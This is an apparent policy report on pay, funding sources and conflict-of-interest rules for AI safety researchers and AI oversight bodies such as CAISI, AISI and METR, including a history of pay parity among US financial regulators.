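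US Tech Force salaries range from roughly $130,000 to $195,000, according to Particle News' *US Tech Force Launches to Hire 1000 Early Career Technologists*. That is good pay for an early-career engineer, but the top of the range is still just below the ordinary federal pay ceiling. Most of the work is also only loosely related to AI safety. Recruits modernise government technology, work that includes AI and data projects, and few are likely to test frontier models.

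The government expects many US Tech Force participants to leave for the private sector. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs the scheme, and OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* promises participants an exclusive recruiting fair with top technology companies at the end of their two years. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* reports that about 25 companies are partners and that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told potential recruits that Mark Zuckerberg and others would be "clamoring for" them afterwards. Kupor has also said he wants talent to stay in government for the long term, but the recruiting fair works against that.

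Tech Force has a separate arrangement for engineering managers, who can take leave from a partner company and return to it later. Kupor said they don't have to sell their stock, according to FedScoop. Unvested stock was a harder problem, because US law restricts outside pay for government work. OPM called this restriction an existential challenge for the scheme, since nearly anyone it wanted to recruit from industry would have unvested stock. The Justice Department has since let managers on leave keep their unvested stock units while they work for the government, according to Briefly's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.

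That decision can close most of the pay gap for the individual. A manager with a government salary of $195,000 whose stock kept vesting at $500,000 a year would make $695,000. But 72% of that would come from the company, and she would plan to return there. Cynthia Brown, a lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected that such people may still be beholden to an outside employer. Her objection would be strongest if the manager came from a frontier lab and worked on AI policy. Particle News lists OpenAI and xAI among the partners.

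| Scheme | Who pays | Pay at an annual rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Donors | $76,800, plus housing and food | 12 weeks, usually extended by 6–12 months |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | $200,000 | 4 months |
| TechCongress, mid-career | Donors | $96,750 | 1 year |
| US Tech Force | US government | $130,000–$195,000 | 2 years |

### Grants to outside researchers

Grants could in principle raise outside researchers' pay, but most fund projects. For example, the British government's £27 million Alignment Project, led by AISI, awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to Granted AI. More than 800 teams applied. Each grant is worth between £50,000 and £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers.

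Even the largest of these grants would cover only 16 months of one researcher's pay at $1 million a year. A university that wins a grant hires on its own pay scale, so the money pays for postdocs and doctoral students at the usual low rates. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund has the same limits. It offers £5 million in all and up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

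Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in early 2025, an average of $370,000 each. Grantees could also get computing support. The AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It too pays mainly for projects, such as new ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

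Coefficient Giving is more flexible. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research, and the funding ranged from credits for using commercial models to start-up money for organisations. An organisation can use a grant for general costs to raise salaries, because its board decides how to spend the money. METR's funding is similarly flexible. Its donors have committed enough for it to promise high salaries for several years, whereas a group that relies on one-year project grants can't safely promise anyone a raise.

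### Money that comes from the labs

Philanthropists could afford to close the whole gap. If 300 technical safety researchers work outside the labs and earn $300,000 on average, which is probably generous, raising them all to $1 million would cost $210 million a year. Anthropic's charges for matching its employees' charitable donations came to $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to fund those raises for more than nine years.

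More donations will follow. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Many of these donors care about AI safety, but others will give to global health, animal welfare or other causes. Restrictions on selling stock after the listing will spread the donations over several years.

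The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is another possible source of funding. In October 2025 it held about 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion, and said it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how much of that would go to independent safety research, and the money for resilience could easily go to cybersecurity products instead of researchers' salaries.

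Some of the labs' support comes in kind. In October 2026 the British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists about £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the companies are giving credits and access to their models, not cash.

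The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, because each company sets the price of its own models. The new lab also can't pay salaries with them, so it will have to pay all its staff from the government's £100 million or with money from other donors. As an independent nonprofit, it may be able to pay more than AISI, which has to follow civil service rules.

### Does this money make outside researchers dependent?

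An organisation may go easy on a company that supports it, even if the company never threatens anyone. Managers who know that next year's budget depends on the company may choose topics that won't embarrass it or describe a bad result more gently, perhaps without noticing. The risk is greatest for organisations that test the donor's models. It is lower at the AI Biosecurity Lab, whose first job is to detect diseases and help treat them, though its staff would still find it awkward to warn that a company whose models they rely on had released a dangerous one.

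METR refuses payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR accepts free model access and usage credits. Much of its work depends on that access, which a lab could withdraw at any time. Horizon has a broader rule and takes no money from companies or governments, according to fundsforNGOs.

Neither rule fully covers money given through a foundation or by a private donor. In 2023 *Politico* reported criticism that Horizon's fellows were working on AI policy in Congress with funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An Anthropic employee who donates her shares is a private individual too, but she may keep many other shares that would lose value if her grantee published something alarming. A charity that refused all such donors would give up much of the new money available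 for AI safety.

Another safeguard is to pool money from several funders and let someone other than the funders choose the recipients. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public bodies among the Alignment Project's backers. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so the project could survive without it. The project is still not fully separate from OpenAI, because one of its expert advisers, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The AI Safety Fund is less independent, because the labs' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, manages it.

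Large gifts paid in advance would do more to protect independence than any of these rules, since a donor can't take back money a charity already has. They are also the only kind of philanthropy here that could raise pay permanently. A charity that spends 5% of its endowment each year would need $14 million to raise one researcher's salary from $300,000 to $1 million indefinitely, or $4.2 billion for all 300. If a lab's founders gave that much in shares and the charity sold them promptly, the charity's researchers would no longer have a stake in the lab's success.

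Few donors are likely to do this soon. Many of those who care most about AI safety expect the most dangerous period to come within a few years, so they would rather spend $4.2 billion now than have a charity spend $210 million of it a year. Paying 300 researchers $1 million a year each instead of $300,000 would cost these donors about $1 billion more over the next five years, and they would have to judge whether the higher salaries would achieve more than spending that $1 billion on extra research.

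## Does lab equity keep people from joining oversight bodies?

A lab researcher who moves into oversight would lose her unvested shares, which may be enough to stop her from applying. If she keeps her vested shares, she has a financial interest in a company that her new employer wants her to examine, so an oversight body can end up with an expert who is not allowed to work on the lab she knows best.

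Nobody has measured how many people stay away from oversight bodies because of lab equity. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it doesn't stop everyone. But American officials worried that unvested stock could cause US Tech Force to fail.

### What she loses by leaving

Unvested stock is easy to count twice. A researcher who leaves a lab with $3 million in stock due to vest over the next three years gives up $1 million a year, but that stock is part of her pay for working there during those years. A comparison of total lab compensation with a government salary already includes it.

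Unvested stock can discourage people from leaving more than the ordinary pay gap does. If the share price has tripled since an employee's grant, she would give up a package that even another lab might not offer a new recruit. A company that badly wants her can make up some of the loss with its own shares, but CAISI and METR have none to offer. Employees also rarely reach a point where they have no unvested stock to lose, because technology companies commonly give new grants before the old ones have fully vested.

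In August 2025 OpenAI also gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses of several million dollars each, according to CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI's decision later that year to end its six-month vesting wait helps only people who leave soon after they arrive. For example, a recruit with a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years would now keep about $417,000 if she left after five months, instead of nothing. The change makes no difference to a colleague who has been there for three years.

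### American conflict-of-interest law

The main American rule is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, which bars executive-branch employees from taking a personal and substantial part in any "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. A spouse's shares count as the employee's own, so a CAISI researcher married to an Anthropic engineer could face the same restrictions as if she had worked there herself. The interests of a company that has agreed to hire her also count. A wilful violation can lead to five years in prison.

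A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or a clearly identifiable group of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of a regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants. A safety rule for developers of frontier models would presumably count too. So would a government test of one lab's model, if the result could directly and predictably affect the lab's value, however small the effect.

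Owning shares in one lab can also bar someone from work on its rivals. The guidance describes an adviser who owns $20,000 of stock in a drug company and is reviewing a competitor's new drug. Approval would reduce sales at the company she has invested in, so she has a financial interest in the decision. She can take part only because her holding is below a $25,000 limit for companies that a decision affects indirectly. A researcher with millions of dollars in Anthropic stock might have to stay out of a test that could delay an OpenAI release.

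For companies directly involved in a matter, the limit is $15,000. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is 180 shares.

An employee above the limit can ask for a waiver. The official who appointed her must decide, in writing and in advance, that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. Members of advisory committees can get a waiver more easily, if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. Agencies must release either kind of waiver on request, although they may withhold some details.

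The best-known waivers for an AI official went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. They let him work on both subjects after he sold many of his investments but kept others. *The New York Times* later reported that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any wrongdoing. When deciding whether to grant a waiver, agencies may weigh a holding against the official's total wealth, which can favour the very rich. A $4 million stake might be a small part of an investor's fortune but would be most of what a typical researcher owns.

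Three further rules limit what a lab can do for a former employee and what she can do in her new job:

- Section 209 bars anyone but the government from supplementing a federal employee's salary, so a lab could not top up $197,200 to $1 million. She may stay in a former employer's genuine pension or stock bonus plan. The ban does not cover unpaid officials or "special government employees", who work for at most 130 days a year.
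- A large parting gift leads to a two-year recusal. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, this applies to payments above $10,000 that the employer decided on after learning about the government job. It does not apply to payments under an established programme that treats people who join the government no better than anyone else.
- Even without a gift, she normally has to stay out of cases that involve her former employer for a year after resigning. Her agency can make an exception if it needs her enough. In one of the regulation's examples, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably can't investigate her old brokerage for insider trading, but might be able to review one of its routine filings.

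Federal law also lets an employee who has to sell stock defer capital gains tax if she gets a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) before selling. Under the rules in the eCFR, she must agree to sell everything that creates the conflict and put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. Special government employees can't get a certificate.

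### An example with $7 million in stock

Suppose a researcher at a publicly traded lab has $4 million in vested shares and $3 million in unvested shares. She takes a job at CAISI at NIST's maximum salary of $197,200.

On the day she leaves, she forfeits the $3 million.

Her vested shares were worth $1.5 million when they vested, and she paid income tax on that amount at the time, as employees generally must (ThinkAdvisor, 2024). The other $2.5 million is a capital gain she hasn't yet paid tax on.

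Her $4 million in shares is 267 times the small-holding limit. She could keep the shares and stay out of anything that affects her old lab, but she might then be of little use to CAISI, because testing leading labs' models is a large part of its work. CAISI could also order her to sell the shares if the conflict seriously interfered with her job.

If she sells without a certificate, she owes nearly $600,000 in federal tax on the gain, plus any state tax. With a certificate, she can reinvest the full $4 million and pay the tax when she sells the new investments. The deferral works like an interest-free loan from the government. If her investments grew by 5% a year and she sold them after ten years, she would have about $285,000 more after federal tax than if she had paid at the start.

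| What she does with her vested shares | What she has left | When she can work on her old lab |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | $4 million in lab stock | Not while she owns them |
| Sells with a certificate | $4 million in funds or bonds | After a year, or sooner with permission |
| Sells without a certificate | $3.4 million | After a year, or sooner with permission |
| Gives them to charity | Nothing | After a year, or sooner with permission |

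With a certificate, the sale costs her little, because she exchanges $4 million in one company for $4 million in many. She may still dislike selling if she thinks the market undervalues the lab, as many of its employees probably do. If the share price then doubled, she would miss a further $4 million gain, more than she forfeited by leaving. But she would avoid the loss if the price fell.

The one-year recusal may be a bigger problem for CAISSI than for her. If she joined for a two-year term, she would spend half of it unable to test the models she understood best. Once she sold her shares, she could work on other labs' models and on rules that apply to all developers.

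If her lab let the $3 million vest anyway as a farewell present, she would have to stay out of cases involving the lab for two years instead of one. If the lab paid her after she started the new job, ethics officials would also have to check whether the payment was an illegal addition to her salary.

Options are harder to deal with than shares. On average, Anthropic's employees can exercise theirs for so little that nearly all the value is profit. The government usually taxes much or all of that profit as income, and certificates of divestiture cover only capital gains. OGE refused a certificate for stock from incentive options (*Certificates of Divestiture and Capital Gains*, 1999) and reached the same conclusion about shares from an employee purchase plan (*Certificates of Divestiture and Capital Gains Requirement*, 1999). If her $4 million were in ordinary options, she could owe around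 $1.5 million in federal income tax in the year she exercised them. She would have owed income tax on that profit eventually, but a government job could force her to pay it all at once.

### Why private shares are harder

These conflict-of-interest rules work best for publicly traded shares. The exemptions for small holdings cover only publicly traded securities, so even $5,000 of stock in a private lab could disqualify someone.

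She may also be unable to sell it until the next tender offer, which may be a year away, and agencies normally allow at most 90 days for a sale they have ordered. The tender offer may be open for only a few weeks, and she has to get her certificate before she sells. The shares are also hard to value. The price investors paid in the last funding round may be well above what anyone would pay for an employee's shares, so an official considering a waiver doesn't know how large the interest is.

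A stock market listing solves much of this, but not immediately. If the schedule reported for Anthropic's staff applied to a former employee with $4 million in shares, she could sell $400,000 on the first day of trading and another $1.4 million after the company reported its 2026 earnings. She couldn't yet sell the remaining $2.2 million, and would have to stay out of cases involving Anthropic until she could.

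A private company's control over these sales also gives it power over people who have left. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

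OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the clause and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Former staff had also worried that OpenAI could shut them out of tender offers. CNBC reported that in some earlier offers it had let current employees sell up to $10 million of stock but former employees only $2 million. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would treat both groups the same.

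These changes removed the most direct threat. Still, someone who evaluates OpenAI's models and has most of her savings in its private stock depends on the company for chances to sell. She might be reluctant to publish something that embarrassed it, even if the company didn't intend to punish her.

### British and European rules

Britain relies more on managers' judgement. Civil servants must declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and must follow their department's instructions about keeping, selling or managing them. Britain has no close criminal-law equivalent to section 208, and officials told to sell get no certificate deferring their tax. AISI could therefore let a researcher keep her OpenAI shares and work only on other companies' models, but if it told her to sell, she would owe the tax straight away.

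The EU's staff rules are closer to the American ones. Officials may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They also may not hold a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake is large enough to impair their independence. A big holding in a lab that the EU AI Office regulates would almost certainly be prohibited. The rules set no monetary limit, so the Commission has to judge smaller holdings case by case.

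### Matt Clifford and ARIA

A British case from 2026 shows that an arrangement can fail even after officials approve it. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, much of it related to AI. He had also advised the Prime Minister on AI. In September he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to keep his ARIA post.

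The science minister told a parliamentary committee by letter that officials had known about the plan since 31 July (McDonald, 2026). In August, officials agreed that Clifford could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not share information from ARIA with the company. The department's interim top civil servant approved the terms.

Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that his jobs at Anthropic and ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest". She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to solve (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*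 (Stan, 2026) notes that *The Guardian* described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs.

He stayed until 6 November under tighter rules. ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards and had asked officials to look at stronger procedures. He did not say when recusal would not be enough.

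Clifford's case is only partly about equity. The published letters concern his job at Anthropic, not any shares he may have received, and ARIA funds research but doesn't regulate AI companies. AI affects so many fields of research that a chair who has to avoid every decision that could help a leading AI company can't do much of the job. The public also has to trust that he does stay out of those decisions. Recusal has the same weaknesses for someone who has left a lab and kept her stock.

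### The CAISI director who lasted four days

Selling or giving up stock doesn't always satisfy critics. In April 2026, the government hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director of CAISI. He started on a Monday and was fired by Thursday.

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), summarising a *Washington Post* article, says that White House officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the Trump administration. Some senior officials had not known about his appointment in advance. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* also cites the *Post* for the claim that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. Officially, the Commerce Department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in another direction, according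 to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026).

The *Post*'s sources were anonymous, but its account is more specific than the department's and fits the timing. It suggests that the objection to Burns was mainly political. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. If so, Burns lost the job even though he had already dealt with at least part of the financial conflict.

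It is unclear how much stock he gave up, or whether it had vested. Less than six weeks after he lost the job, the Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had filed to go public.

A researcher who gives up stock to join CAISI can't be sure the public will see her work. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to ABC News, and members of Congress started asking why in August.

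### Nonprofits that evaluate labs

Section 208 doesn't apply to nonprofits such as METR, which can decide for themselves whether staff may own lab stock. American charities have to say on their tax returns whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but the law doesn't require them to make researchers sell shares. METR refuses payment from labs for its evaluations, which protects its income from their influence but doesn't address shares that employees already owned when they joined.

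An evaluator can ask staff to disclose their holdings, keep them off projects involving companies whose stock they own, or require them to sell. Disclosure alone is weak. If readers learned that one of a report's writers owned $4 million of the lab's stock, they still couldn't tell whether that had led her to soften a finding. Keeping her off the project works better, but METR has only about 35 staff and sends very small teams into labs. If three of the five people with the right skills used to work at the lab, a strict rule would leave only two to evaluate it.

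Requiring staff to sell their shares is the cleanest solution, but it costs them more than it would cost a federal official, because certificates of divestiture, which defer the tax on the sale, are only for the executive branch. If the researcher with $4 million in vested shares joined METR instead of CAISI and sold them all, she would owe the nearly $600,000 in tax that year. Congress could extend the deferral to independent evaluators, perhaps only to those that the government has approved to audit AI companies. But any approved firm could then offer its recruits a tax break, including firms that earn most of their money by consulting for labs.

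### Ways to reduce the problem

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what they are. This works well once the trustee has sold the original shares and bought others. Until then, she knows what she owns, and American rules still count the shares as hers. If the shares are in a private lab, the trustee may not be able to sell them either.

Labs could let staff take public-service leave while their stock keeps vesting, as US Tech Force's managers can. The researcher in the example would then keep her $3 million, but at CAISI or AISI this would worsen conflicts of interest, because she would be receiving shares in a company she might have to test. An agreement to return to the lab would itself create a conflict, because section 208 also covers the interests of a future employer.

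A private fund could instead pay people for the stock they give up. For vested shares in a private lab, this could be fairly cheap. A fund that paid $4 million would receive shares worth about the same, so it would lose money mainly if they fell in value. But the lab would usually have to agree to the sale. Unvested stock is much more expensive to replace, because the fund gets nothing in return. Paying $3 million each to 20 researchers would cost $60 million, six times CAISSI's yearly budget.

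Such payments can be legal if they are made before the recipient joins the government. In the 1980s the aircraft maker Boeing gave lump sums to five executives who were leaving for federal jobs, and the US government sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the payments didn't violate the ban on supplementing official salaries, because the executives weren't yet government employees when they received them. A fund would therefore have to pay the whole amount in advance and couldn't demand it back if the researcher left after a month. It would also have to find donors who didn't own lab stock, or people would suspect it of placing officials friendly to the labs in government.

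A lab could make the same payment itself. Some Wall Street banks pay out unvested stock early to employees who enter government, as Goldman Sachs did for its president, Gary Cohn, when he joined the White House in 2017. Critics object that the bank may be buying goodwill from someone who will soon make decisions about it. A lab could spare a departing employee the two-year recusal only by offering the same terms to people who leave for other employers, and no lab wants to pay its researchers to join a competitor.

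The two-year recusal may be acceptable, because CAISI and AISI each test models from several companies. A researcher who took $3 million in cash from one lab and sold all her shares could spend those two years testing other companies' models. The cash would cover the loss that a certificate of divestiture doesn't, and the sale would end her financial stake in the lab before her first day. But the lab would choose which of its staff could afford to become regulators, and would have little reason to choose its harshest critics.

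## How did US financial regulators come to be paid more than other officials?

A lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can earn up to $259,000 a year, while the equivalent job at an ordinary federal agency pays at most $187,000. Congress created this difference in stages, starting with the bank regulators in 1989. It wanted the regulators to be able to hire experienced people without taking them from one another, but it never told them to match what banks or law firms pay.

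### The savings-and-loan crisis

More than 1,000 American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mortgages, failed between 1986 and 1995. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In September 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal* reported that analysts partly blamed the industry's regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, for paying too little in the early 1980s to attract experienced examiners.

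The board had since moved its examiners outside the federal salary caps and built up its staff, in part by hiring from other banking agencies, which left other regulators short of staff. The move was probably illegal. A senior official at the GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded that the board had acted improperly in creating three offices that did not follow the caps.

### What the 1989 law says

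Congress dealt with both problems in the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), *Public Law 101-73* (1989). Section 1202 lets the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, set basic pay without regard to the General Schedule. Section 1203 gives the same freedom to the regulator of credit unions, and section 1210 to the regulator of farm lenders. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, could already set their own pay.

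Section 1206 requires seven agencies, including the FDIC and the Comptroller, to tell each other and Congress what they pay and to "seek to maintain comparability". These sections require the agencies to compare their pay only with that of other federal regulators, not with bank salaries. People later called this pay parity, but the agencies only have to seek comparability, and officials told the GAO years later that they had never aimed for identical packages.

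The Comptroller's office and the Office of Thrift Supervision, the new regulator of savings institutions, introduced their pay schemes in January 1991, according to GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991).

### Later laws

Congress then extended the approach to other financial regulators.

| Year | Law | Agencies covered | Whose pay they must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | FIRREA | Regulators of banks, savings institutions, credit unions and farm lenders | One another's, and in most cases the Federal Reserve's |
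| 1992 | Housing finance law | Regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The Federal Reserve's and three bank regulators' |
| January 2002 | Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act | SEC | The FIRREA agencies' |
| May 2002 | Farm bill | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | The FIRREA agencies' |
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and Office of Financial Research | The FIRREA agencies' |

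The CFTC, which regulates futures and other derivatives, got its pay powers in a farm bill because futures markets grew out of trade in crops, and the agriculture committees still oversee it. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added the two bodies it created to FIRREA's list (U.S. Code, *Comparability in compensation schedules*, 2019). The SEC has a separate section, which was still in the U.S. Code in November 2026.

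GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) points out that the SEC and CFTC had to seek pay comparability with the bank regulators, which had no duty to consider pay at the SEC or CFTC. If the FDIC gave its lawyers a large raise, for example, the SEC would have to consider doing the same. The Federal Reserve had no duty to match any other agency's pay, although it agreed to share its pay data.

### Why the SEC wanted parity

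The SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*, a 2002 report to Congress, described a staffing crisis. In fiscal year 2000 the agency lost 17.5% of its attorneys, compared with 8.2% of attorneys across the federal government. Since 2000, private firms had offered some departing senior attorneys $185,000 to $250,000, much more than the SEC paid.

The SEC objected to the pay gap with other regulators, whose staff did nearly identical work for up to 40% more. A second-year attorney could earn at most $72,000 at the SEC, while the FDIC paid up to $97,800 for similar experience. The SEC didn't ask to match law and accounting firms. It wrote that it could never pay what they did, "nor should it", because public service always involves some sacrifice.

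By then the SEC had tried most of the exceptions that ordinary federal pay rules allow. In 1992 it got permission to pay experienced attorneys and accountants special rates, about 10% above normal. Two years later the government introduced annual local pay rises that staff on special rates couldn't receive, so the 10% advantage gradually disappeared. AISI's technical allowance has a similar weakness.

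The SEC never tried critical pay, which officials called the "Nobel Laureate" provision because of how hard it was to get.

Under the SEC's modest parity plan, staff in Washington would get at least 8% more and staff in New York at least 11% more, with larger rises for some experienced attorneys, accountants and examiners. The SEC deliberately set its new scale towards the lower end of what the other regulators paid.

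Pay parity could stop regulators from outbidding each other, but that wasn't the main way they lost staff between 1990 and 2006. The GAO counted 15,627 employees who moved between nine regulators or resigned in those years, and 86% of them left federal employment. The share who went to another of the nine never exceeded 8% in a year. Some officials believed that comparable pay had kept this share low. They may be right, but the GAO's figures begin after FIRREA, so they don't cover earlier movement.

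### When finance pulled away

The gap between regulators and the industry widened as these laws took effect. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef, 2012) compares pay in finance with pay in the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. Finance workers earned much more than others before 1940, then lost most of that advantage and regained it from the 1980s. By 2006 they earned about 70% more than other workers.

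Part of that difference reflects education, because finance hires more graduates. Philippon and Reshef therefore also compared people with similar schooling, and found that finance paid no more than other industries until 1990 but 50% more by 2006. The premium for top executives reached 250%. Finance jobs had also become less secure, and Philippon and Reshef estimated that this risk could explain about half of the rise in the average premium.

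This timing suggests that the two pay laws addressed different problems. When the savings-and-loan regulator couldn't attract examiners in the early 1980s, finance was paying fairly ordinary wages, so low government pay was probably the main reason. By 2002 finance wages had risen so far that the SEC would still have paid much less than the industry even if it had matched every other regulator.

In a 2009 working-paper version, Philippon and Reshef argued that regulators lacked the skills to keep up with the industry before the crises of the 1930s and 2008, because finance paid so much that government could not attract and keep highly skilled financial workers. This is a plausible reading of their data, but they measured pay in finance, not regulators' abilities. The main bank regulators and the SEC also had their special pay powers well before 2008, so if low pay contributed to that crisis,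 parity among regulators had not raised their pay enough.

### What parity pays now

The table compares salaries in Washington, DC. The General Schedule figures come from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) and the others from job postings: FDIC's *Advisor to the Director*, FDIC's *Senior Review Examiner, CG-570-15*, SEC's *Attorney* (2026) and SEC's *Senior Attorney* (2026). The second General Schedule row shows the equivalent of the two senior jobs below it.

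| Job | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule, grade 14 | $143,913 | $187,093 |
| FDIC adviser, grade 14 (must be a qualified bank examiner) | $158,305 | $257,500 |
| SEC enforcement attorney | $153,114 | $259,402 |
| General Schedule, grade 15 | $169,279 | $197,200 |
| FDIC senior review examiner, grade 15 | $186,206 | $257,500 |
| SEC senior attorney, grade 16 | $174,859 | $292,300 |

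The advantage is small at the bottom of each pay range and grows toward the top. An SEC enforcement attorney starts at least 6% above the General Schedule minimum but can earn up to 39% more than its maximum. The FDIC's minimums are within a dollar of the fourth step of the equivalent General Schedule grade. The SEC's *Compensation Overview* explains that new recruits usually start below the top of the range, depending on their experience. Most of the benefit therefore goes to people who stay, who can keep getting raises after other federal employees have reached their maximum pay.

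The SEC has a ceiling too. The $292,300 maximum is exactly the Vice President's salary for 2026, as published in the Federal Register (2026).

Private law firms pay much more than the SEC. The SEC asks applicants for grade 14 enforcement jobs to have three years' legal experience. In 2025 the largest American firms typically paid a lawyer with that experience $310,000 before bonus, about twice the SEC's starting salary for the job and more than the agency pays its most experienced senior attorneys. The same comparison is harder to make for bank examiners, because banks have no standard pay scale for the risk and compliance staff they recruit from regulators.

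An AI regulator with the SEC's pay powers could pay researchers slightly more than METR's mid-2026 minimum of about $286,000. It would still pay less than a third of the $1 million that Epoch AI estimates for most frontier lab researchers.

### Who pays for it

Bank regulators can afford higher salaries because the industry pays for them. In a report from the early 1990s, the GAO explained that the FDIC, the Comptroller's office and the Office of Thrift Supervision covered their costs by charging the institutions they oversaw. FIRREA requires that fees on credit unions pay the salaries of their regulator's staff. These agencies therefore don't need money from Congress to raise their examiners' pay.

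The SEC also collects fees from the industry, but it can spend only what Congress appropriates. This limit nearly kept it from introducing pay parity. The SEC expected to collect $1.33 billion in fees in fiscal year 2003 and needed $76 million of it, less than 6%, for the new pay scale. The White House budget office refused to include the money in the President's budget. The administration would only let the SEC ask for about $25 million in leftover fees to start the new scale. In July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress authorised $102.7 million for higher pay.

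Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC now adjusts its fee on sales of securities so that it collects about as much as Congress has appropriated. In May 2025 it cut the fee to zero for the rest of the fiscal year because it had already collected enough. Because of these fees, the SEC's budget costs taxpayers almost nothing, but Congress still sets its size. The CFTC has the same kind of pay powers but is in a weaker position because it has no fee income to offset its budget.

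CAISI has neither special pay powers nor fee income. If Congress gave it only the pay powers, higher salaries would mean fewer staff. Its whole budget would cover 34 researchers at the SEC's maximum salary, compared with 50 at the current federal pay ceiling.

A levy on AI developers could easily raise that money. Anthropic alone had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a 0.06% charge on that quarter's revenue would cover CAISSI's budget for a year. But CAISSI has no power to charge the labs, so Congress would have to create the levy.

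Industry fees can also make a regulator depend on the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision got 12–15% of its revenue from one institution, Washington Mutual, which could have switched regulators by changing its charter. The office was slow to act against Washington Mutual's risky lending, and the bank failed in 2008. Dodd-Frank abolished the office. An AI levy would fall on only a few large companies, so the law would need to set the amount and prevent them from choosing their regulator.

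### Britain

Britain's main financial regulators also set their own pay and charge the industry for it, whereas AISI gets its money from the Treasury. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, is funded by fees on those firms. A levy on banks and insurers pays for the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. Neither the FCA nor the Bank has to follow civil service pay scales, and the Bank's governor earns £495,000, more than twice the Prime Minister's salary. Even so, some FCA employees went on strike for the first time in 2022, after the regulator scrapped their bonuses.

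### Changes in 2025 and 2026

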